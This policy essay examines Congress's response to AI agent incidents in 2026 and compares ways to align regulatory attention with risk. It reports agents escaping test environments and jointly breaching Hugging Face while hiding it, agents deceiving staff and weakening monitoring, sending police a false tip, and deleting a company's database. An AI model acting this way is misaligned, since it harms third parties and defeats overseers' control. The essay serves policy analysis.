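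The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, and many have already promised subpoenas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

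A majority doesn't guarantee a law, because any bill must survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if the Democrats were united, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI, which several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against to protect their own jurisdictions.

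Three bills on frontier models were under discussion by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.
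- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

Baumgartner and Jones found that attention shifts more easily than law, since a hearing needs only a willing chairman, while a statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. So far, the breach has produced a burst of attention but not of legislation. It is still unknown whether Congress will overreact.

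### Whether members of Congress learned something new

Attention to agents rose after a visible event, as all three theories predict. But a sensible person would also pay more attention after an event that revealed something about the risk.

Suppose a senator thinks that AI companies control their test agents either badly, in which case there is a 50 percent chance of a serious breach each year, or well, in which case the chance is 2 percent. At first she puts the probability of bad control at 10 percent. After a breach, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

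0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

A better-informed colleague had already put it at 80 percent.

| | Probability of bad control, before and after | Chance of a breach in the next year, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Senator new to the subject | 10% → 74% | 7% → 37% |
| Better-informed colleague | 80% → 99% | 40% → 50% |

The newcomer should become more than five times as worried about the coming year, and her colleague only slightly more worried. Most members of Congress were probably more like the newcomer, so a sharp rise in their concern could be rational. The numbers are invented. Someone who already expected a breach every year or two would have had little reason to change her mind.

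The breach showed that hundreds of agents meant to work separately could cooperate against an outside company, and that they would try to hide what they were doing. It also cast doubt on OpenAI's controls. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Some of what the breach revealed was therefore new only to outsiders.

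In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more incidents in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites in OpenAI's case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic reported in October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These disclosures show that the Hugging Face breach wasn't an isolated incident, but they don't prove that agents were getting worse, because companies may have found these cases by looking harder.

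The timing of the response is harder to explain by new facts alone. If they had driven the whole response, it should have grown most after the reports of 26 August. Hawley's inquiry fits that explanation, because he said he was responding to OpenAI's findings. But in his letter he also cited researchers at Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. One of the most serious attempts at a bipartisan bill, by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was reportedly prompted more by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, than by the breach.

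Coxon resigned in early September with a viral post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". When an insider gives up a good job to issue a warning, that is some evidence of danger, since he has seen things outsiders haven't. But his post seems to have moved these senators more than METR's report did, even though it contained far less information about how agents behave. That looks like an effect of salience, and perhaps the start of an availability cascade. The approaching election gave members another reason to be seen acting.

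The breach seems to have given Congress good reason to pay more attention to agents. Salience probably had more influence on when members acted and which danger they talked about. The evidence comes from one event in an election year, when companies were also using agents more, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise in attention the breach caused.

### Which systems the bills would reach

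The published descriptions of the bills suggest that most would apply to a handful of frontier laboratories and would affect everyday tools only indirectly.

| Bill | Whom it mainly covers | Everyday coding agents | Model supply chains | Orchestration tooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran | Leading AI companies | Only through the model | No | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Consumer agents and major platforms | No | No | Yes, for consumer agents |
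| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Developers of the most advanced models | Only through the model | Partly, against foreign interference | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents | Yes, mostly voluntary | No | Yes, mostly voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Frontier developers | Mainly through the model | No | No |

The AI AGENT Act would regulate orchestration tooling most extensively. NIST would choose or develop standards for proving an agent's identity and for limiting and revoking its permissions, and the FTC would register the companies that provide agents. But Warner's office drafted the bill before the breach, largely to increase competition among online platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, or how much more exposed to attack platforms would be if they had to admit agents.

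The Stop Rogue AI Act fits ordinary coding agents most closely. An inventory would have shown PocketOS, the booking company that lost its database, which agents could reach its live systems, and a good log would have recorded what they did. Neither would have stopped the deletion, but someone reading the inventory might have noticed that a coding agent had access it didn't need. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that covers models inside other companies' tools, the car-rental firms that lost their bookings might have had a claim against the model's developer.

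Model supply chains get the least attention, even though the victim was a hosting site. The bills focus on the company whose agents broke in. None appears to require hosting sites to check files or protect the models they store. The White House's voluntary scheme also exempts models with openly published weights, however capable they are.

Still, there is a reasonable case for starting with the laboratories. Inspecting the few that exist would cost much less than supervising every business that uses an agent, and a failure there could be far worse than a lost database. Laboratories also use agents for everyday software work. In October, OpenAI reported that agents doing its internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The SAFE AI Act would cover agents like these because it would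 require tests before a company uses a new model internally.

### Demonstrated risks and the case for restraint

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Congress to focus on the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from the incidents. In *EFF to Lawmakers* (2026), Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly argue that well-established security practices, such as stronger isolation of tests and better monitoring, could have prevented the breach or limited the damage. They want legislation to close gaps in existing law so AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with other people's security.

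The incidents in ordinary software work support this. Basic precautions would have limited most of them too, and a changed password was enough to protect the utility in Monterrey. Rules aimed only at catastrophe can miss such cases. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a court to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. No public information suggests that the Hugging Face breach came close to either threshold. After criticism, Anthropic said it would reconsider them.

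EFF's approach is weak against dangers that may do irreparable damage the first time they occur. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that the recent incidents were "warning shots" and that researchers have no reliable way to monitor models whose reasoning people can't read. Better isolation would help against a more capable agent, but nobody knows for how long. Congress could require known precautions now, without first settling how likely a catastrophe is, and pay for research into the rest.

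The Trump administration prefers to leave most of this to the companies. At a G20 meeting in early September, American officials urged other governments to avoid rules that could hinder profits or change how products work. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that commits participating companies to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. At the hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let agents operate unchecked when it restricts its own internet so heavily.

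The best argument for the voluntary approach is that it is faster. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Companies have also shown some restraint on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time.

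But Lau and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. A company that did that before the breach may do it again once the publicity fades, and a voluntary accord gives outsiders little power to stop it. The accord also doesn't help a business like PocketOS decide what access to give the coding agent it already uses.

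## Ways to bring attention closer to risk

Members of Congress took up AI agents only after hundreds of agents had broken into a well-known company. To act on a danger before it makes the news, officials need another way to find it and a reason to respond. Reformers have suggested several methods since the early 1990s, and governments have tried most of them in other fields, such as food labelling and aviation. These methods address different causes of neglect. A panel of experts, for example, can compare only the risks it knows about, so it would miss faults that every victim has kept quiet.

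### Experts at the centre of government

Stephen Breyer, a judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, proposed the best-known remedy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought American agencies did too much about some risks and too little about others because politicians responded to the public's mistaken fears. He wanted a small group of civil servants to compare risks across government and move resources from small problems to large ones.

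Pierce (2023), in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*, treats this plan as an expansion of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA, a White House office, has reviewed agencies' major rules since 1981 and has about 45 permanent staff, mainly economists, lawyers and policy analysts. Breyer would have added scientists, because economists can miss costs and benefits that depend on chemistry or medicine.

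Kuran and Sunstein supported such a group and also proposed a congressional risk committee with a say over both laws and spending. It would rank risks, publicise misallocations and introduce bills to correct them. They also wanted outside scientists to check the evidence behind proposed rules, and an independent website to give the probability of each harm in simple terms, with links to the detailed science. The website would also publish opinion surveys in pairs, one anonymous and one not. If many people doubted a scare in private but endorsed it in public, the difference would show the doubters that they were not alone, which could stop a reputational cascade.

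Kuran and Sunstein illustrated how much these reforms might achieve with an estimate that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money. The figure comes from Tammy Tengs's dissertation, so Heinzerling's objections to her data apply here too. Comparing risks may still be worthwhile, but the gain is probably much smaller than Kuran and Sunstein hoped.

They also cautiously supported laws, passed by then in twelve American states, that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They admitted that fear of a lawsuit might silence people who know of real dangers. That would be a serious drawback of similar laws for AI tools, whose faults already get too little publicity.

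The United States never created Breyer's group, so the best evidence comes from OIRA. Pierce reports that its yearly accounts put the benefits of major rules at about six times their costs, under presidents of both parties. Agencies have also hired more economists because they expect OIRA to check their work. But the accounts rely on estimates that agencies made before their rules took effect and have rarely checked since. The accounts also leave out rules that agencies never wrote, so they can't show whether the office reduces neglect.

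Whether such a group is compatible with democracy depends on its powers. Kahan and colleagues objected earlier that rule by insulated experts hides political choices from voters. That objection applies most strongly to a group that can move money, as Breyer's could. Even Kuran and Sunstein thought his plan treated risk too much as a technical matter.

Pierce answers the democratic objection by saying that the president can dismiss OIRA's head at any time, while the permanent staff keep policy steady. But that power also lets the president tell the head to ignore a danger or pursue a popular one, so making the office more accountable leaves it less insulated from political pressure. Steinzor (2012) would abolish OIRA's role in regulation and have presidents supervise agencies through the heads they appoint. A group that only published its rankings would avoid most of these difficulties, though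 agencies could ignore it.

A central office of this kind would help most with orchestration tooling, because no agency is responsible for software that every industry uses, and the office could assign the job to one. It could also argue for research on detecting backdoors in models. But it would need estimates of harm that nobody has yet.

### Panels of ordinary people

Kahan and colleagues wanted a procedure that was rational and respected people's differing values. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already developed a candidate, partly in response to the EPA's 1987 comparison. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) pointed out that most earlier rankings had described risks in ways that made them hard to compare, and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible.

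In one method for ranking risks, experts describe each risk on a sheet with the same layout. The sheet covers attributes such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event and whether people can control their exposure. Panel members read the sheets and rank the risks on their own. They then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the ranking of risks those answers imply. Someone who puts oil spills above influenza but says that deaths matter most has to think about the contradiction. The panel then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking, after which members rank the risks again on their own and are free to dissent.

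In autumn 2012, 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica used the method to rank ten threats to the United States. They worked in three groups and received $100 each for five or six hours. On average, they ranked pandemic influenza first, followed by hurricanes, earthquakes and tornadoes. All four kinds of terrorist attack on the list ranked below these, although terrorism is a textbook example of a dreaded risk. Participants also agreed with one another more at the end than at the beginning.

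Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second sessions, so the organisers could test for the availability heuristic. The groups ranked hurricanes fourth before the storm, then third and second after it, but the difference in individual rankings was small enough that it could have been due to chance. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The panels had no power over any budget, and the evidence that participants like the method is stronger than the evidence that governments act on the results. Panels also struggle when facts are missing. One of the 2012 groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first and another ranked it sixth, mainly because they disagreed about how likely it was. A panel would have the same trouble ranking the risk of poisoned training data.

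Coding agents would make a better subject, because there is enough evidence to fill in most of a sheet. The panel might still conclude that coding agents deserve little attention. The 2012 participants cared most about deaths and serious injuries, and ranked cyberattacks on critical infrastructure last. In most known failures of coding agents, people have lost data, money or time. A low ranking would be some evidence against the claim that these agents are neglected, if the sheet gave fair weight to rare, very large losses.

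### Letters asking agencies to act

John Graham, who had worked with Tengs on the disputed estimates, became head of OIRA in 2001. That September, OMB (2001), the budget office that includes OIRA, announced the "prompt letter". Until then, OIRA had publicly used its analysts only to review what agencies had decided to do. A prompt letter asked an agency to consider something it wasn't doing, or to act sooner. The letters had no legal force, but OIRA published them so that others could see whether the agency responded.

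One of the first two letters concerned trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had estimated that listing them on food labels would eventually prevent 2,500 to 5,600 deaths a year. It put the benefits over 20 years at $25 billion to $59 billion and the costs at $400 million to $850 million, so the lowest estimate of the benefits was about 29 times the highest estimate of the costs. The FDA issued the final rule in July 2003 (Graham, 2003), and labels had to list trans fats from 2006.

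Restrepo (2017), in *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell*, reports a drop of 52.5 percent between 1999–2000 and 2009–10. Labels on processed food may not explain the whole decline. New dietary advice in 2005 also encouraged manufacturers to change their recipes, and one type of trans fat that occurs naturally in dairy products fell by 51.3 percent, almost as much as the type most associated with processed oils.

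The letter's own effect is harder to judge. OMB acknowledged that the FDA had proposed the rule in November 1999, and a consumer group had asked for one as early as 1994. The letter may have sped up the FDA's work, but the problem was already known. Harned and Gaudio make this objection in *OMB Prompt Letters* and conclude that the letters did little to improve agencies' priorities. As lawyers for a small-business lobby, they wanted OIRA to spend its time cutting existing rules. They do credit some effect to the other early letter, which asked the workplace safety agency to consider promoting defibrillators. In 2003 the agency published advice encouraging them.

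In another letter, in 2002, OIRA urged stronger corporate governance at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had to take control of both in 2008. Better governance might not have saved them, but OIRA had at least drawn attention to two important companies that most voters knew little about.

The practice soon faded. Revesz and Livermore (2009), in *New Executive Order Governing Regulatory Review*, counted only fifteen letters, the last in April 2006. OIRA had no duty to send them, no budget for them and no public method for choosing their subjects, and agencies had no duty to answer. One letter passed on 49 suggestions for reform, almost all from the regulated companies.

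Revesz and Livermore wanted OIRA to work from petitions instead. Anyone can petition a federal agency to make a rule, but agencies can leave petitions unanswered for years. Under their plan, each agency would bring the past year's petitions to its annual planning meeting with OIRA. Petitioners could explain why the benefits would exceed the costs, and the agency would keep the final decision. Their paper *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* argues that this would focus OIRA on neglected subjects without letting it choose them freely. Someone would still have to write each petition, so subjects with no organised supporters would remain at a disadvantage.

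Letters seem to work best when an agency already has the power to act and a nearly finished proposal. Orchestration tooling fits this better than the other two domains, because NIST has already published guidance on protecting access tokens. OIRA could ask purchasing officials to make parts of that guidance binding on government suppliers. OIRA could do little about an online shop's coding agent, because no agency has clear responsibility for it.

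### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood when they could safely descend, and their jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worries them, however minor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to collect the reports because it thought people would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's staff remove the names, analyse the reports and pass on the lessons.

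Reporting also protects the person who made the mistake. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation if she reports it within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the rules for this waiver, which does not cover crimes or accidents. Reports now exceed 10,000 a month and total more than 2.3 million, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

People choose whether to report, so the number of reports measures risk no better than a count from an AI incident database. The reporting system is better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had noticed, and a single good report may be enough to do that.

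A similar system would suit orchestration tooling and coding agents. In the plumbing example, every business with the faulty connector could learn of the fault from one report before another of them overpaid. The reports would also give researchers a list that does not depend on the news, which would make capture–recapture estimates more reliable.

Programmers have no licence to protect, so they would gain less than pilots do from a confidential reporting system. Many would be more worried about breaking a confidentiality agreement or giving a customer evidence for a lawsuit. Legislators would have to give people who report problems protection against both. Such a system would help less with model supply chains, because people cannot report a backdoor they haven't noticed.

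### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting does not depend on goodwill, but it covers only what the law defines as an incident. Under the main AI laws, an incident must be much more serious than an ordinary software failure.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's frontier-model law | New York's frontier-model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of the most powerful models |
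| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's definition |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
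| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| Start | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary failure of a coding agent or connector | No | No | No |

According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, Article 73 is meant to detect risks early and allow quick action. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says reports go to national market surveillance authorities. The deadlines in the table match those in the summary by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training.

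The Commission expected the Article 73 duty to apply from August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before December 2027, whether or not its own starting date moved.

Under California's law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody and did far less damage, so it would not have triggered a report. The theft of access tokens from Drift and the tampering with LiteLLM would not have triggered one either, because no frontier model caused the harm. Even if a patient died because someone had altered her dentist's dictation program, the law would not apply, because the speech model would be far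 too small.

Even the Hugging Face breach is a borderline case under California's law, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, but the company would have had to decide whether their behaviour met that standard, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

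These laws are suited to rare disasters at frontier laboratories, and states are extending them slowly. Brennen reports that Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 to add yearly outside audits, and that Connecticut protected employees who raise concerns but did not require incident reports.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to the three domains because it covers ordinary software, including some connectors. But its reporting duties concern security, so they clearly cover a flaw that attackers exploit but probably not a connector that confuses cents with dollars. A better law for coding agents and tooling would set a much lower reporting threshold, such as a deletion or leak affecting several customers, and require only a short report. If the threshold were too low, the agency would get more reports than its staff could read.

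### Inspecting at random

An agency could also look for faults itself, as in the "police patrol" described earlier. Suppose 10,000 companies use coding agents on live systems, and 4 percent of them, or 400, have a serious hidden fault, such as backups that the agent can delete. The chance that a random company is free of the fault is 0.96. The chance that 100 random inspections find at least one fault is therefore about

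1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

On average, the inspectors would find four. An agency that waits for complaints may receive none, because a fault that hasn't yet caused damage has no victim to complain. In the earlier example of a harm that victims struggle to trace, only 0.2 percent of cases led to a complaint. At that rate, even if the faults at all 400 companies caused harm, the agency should expect fewer than one complaint, with about a 45 percent chance of receiving none.

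The result depends heavily on how common the fault is and how well inspectors recognise it.

| Companies with the fault | Chance that inspectors recognise it | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 98% |
| 4% | 50% | 87% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% |

If inspectors can reliably recognise the fault and don't find it in 100 random inspections, the agency could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of companies have it. An absence of complaints can't support such a conclusion.

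A hundred inspections give only a rough measure of the problem, however. If inspectors found four faults, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. That is enough to show that a problem exists, but not to rank it precisely against others.

Evidence from workplace safety inspections is encouraging. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied random inspections by California's workplace safety agency in dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4 percent more in the inspected group, and the cost of injury claims fell 26 percent. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put companies out of business.

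Those inspectors knew what a dangerous machine looked like and had the legal power to enter. An AI inspector would need similar powers and a list of companies that use agents, which no government has. If only volunteers took part, the sample would no longer be random, and the most careless companies would probably stay away.

Random inspection would be most useful for coding agents, because an inspector can quickly check whether an agent can delete live data and its backups. It would also work for connectors and gateways, where she could check how much access each token gives. For model supply chains, she could ask where a model came from, but she couldn't detect a well-hidden backdoor.

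### Courts, insurers and government buyers

A company may also take care because it expects to pay for the damage it causes. Liability can protect people without public alarm, because one victim can sue even if nobody else has heard of the problem. Suppose separate backups would cost a software supplier $3,000 a year. Without them, there is a 1 percent chance each year that its customers lose data worth $1 million, so the backups prevent an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the supplier has to pay for every loss in full, it will buy them.

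Victims often recover much less. Some never discover the cause, and others have signed contracts that cap their claims. If they recover a fifth of their losses on average, the backups save the supplier only $2,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $3,000 on them. The incentive is even weaker for a supplier with few assets, because it can go bankrupt rather than pay. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses by people who had no contract with the company at fault. The rental firms that lost their bookings would therefore have had difficulty suing the maker of the coding agent.

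Legislators can change who has to pay for harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that rules work better when lawmakers identify the harm precisely and target whoever is best placed to prevent it. For coding agents, the best-placed party will often be the supplier that sets the permissions and keeps the backups. For connectors, it is less clear who that is, because several companies and volunteers may share responsibility for prevention. For model supply chains, it makes more sense to hold the software firm liable than the anonymous stranger whose model it chose.

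Insurers can learn from losses that never reach the news. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on malpractice claims. The largest group of claims involved breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. The society adopted standards for monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen, and anaesthetists' premiums later fell, though researchers disagree about how much the standards contributed. Salience had some influence even here, because a television exposé in 1982 had embarrassed the profession.

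AI is harder to insure because insurers have little past data and can't easily spread a loss that hits thousands of customers through one connector. They may refuse cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance can also make customers less careful, unless the insurer checks their precautions. Insurance would best suit companies' own losses from coding agents, since insurers can ask about backups and permissions before setting a price.

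Governments can influence suppliers through what they buy, without regulating anyone else. In the mid-1980s, when most carmakers were resisting airbags, the US government's purchasing agency ordered about 5,000 Ford cars fitted with them, which gave Ford a customer for airbags before any law required them. The conditions suggested earlier for government software suppliers, such as listing their models and limiting permissions, would work the same way.

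Purchasing rules could help in all three domains, especially for model supply chains, where inventories are still voluntary. But they do little for a dentist whose supplier never sells to the government, and small suppliers may not be able to afford the paperwork. They are also easy to reverse. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a 2022 policy that had required software suppliers to attest to secure development, and left agencies to set their own requirements. Purchasing rules can also follow salience rather than risk, as when officials banned DeepSeek's models but required no checks for altered American models.

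### Matching the mechanism to the cause

A harm can be neglected because the public can't see it, the people it affects are poorly organised, the law has no category for it, or nobody has counted it. The table shows which of these causes each mechanism addresses and the domain where it seems most useful.

| Mechanism | Low visibility | Weak organisation | Missing legal category | Missing data | Most useful for |
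|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central expert group | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Orchestration tooling |
| Lay panel | Partly | Yes | No | No | Coding agents |
| Prompt letters and petition reviews | Yes | Partly | No | No | Orchestration tooling |
| Confidential reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Orchestration tooling |
| Mandatory reporting | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, for what it covers | Frontier models, under current AI laws |
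| Random inspection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Coding agents |
| Liability | No | Partly | Partly | No | Coding agents |
| Insurance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Coding agents |
| Public purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Model supply chains |

These entries are judgements rather than measurements, and much depends on how each measure is designed. Mandatory reporting gets a "no" for missing legal categories because it uses whatever categories the legislature wrote. The federal bills now under discussion could change some of the entries, especially if Congress requires companies to keep inventories of their agents.

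Expert groups and lay panels can't compare risks well without data from reports or inspections, and insurers need a record of losses before they can set a sensible price. Governments could begin with their own software suppliers, because contracts can require these companies to list their agents and accept random inspections without a new law. These suppliers may be more careful than most companies, so inspectors could easily underestimate how common a fault is elsewhere. But if even 4 percent of them had backups that an agent could delete, officials would have good reason to check other companies.
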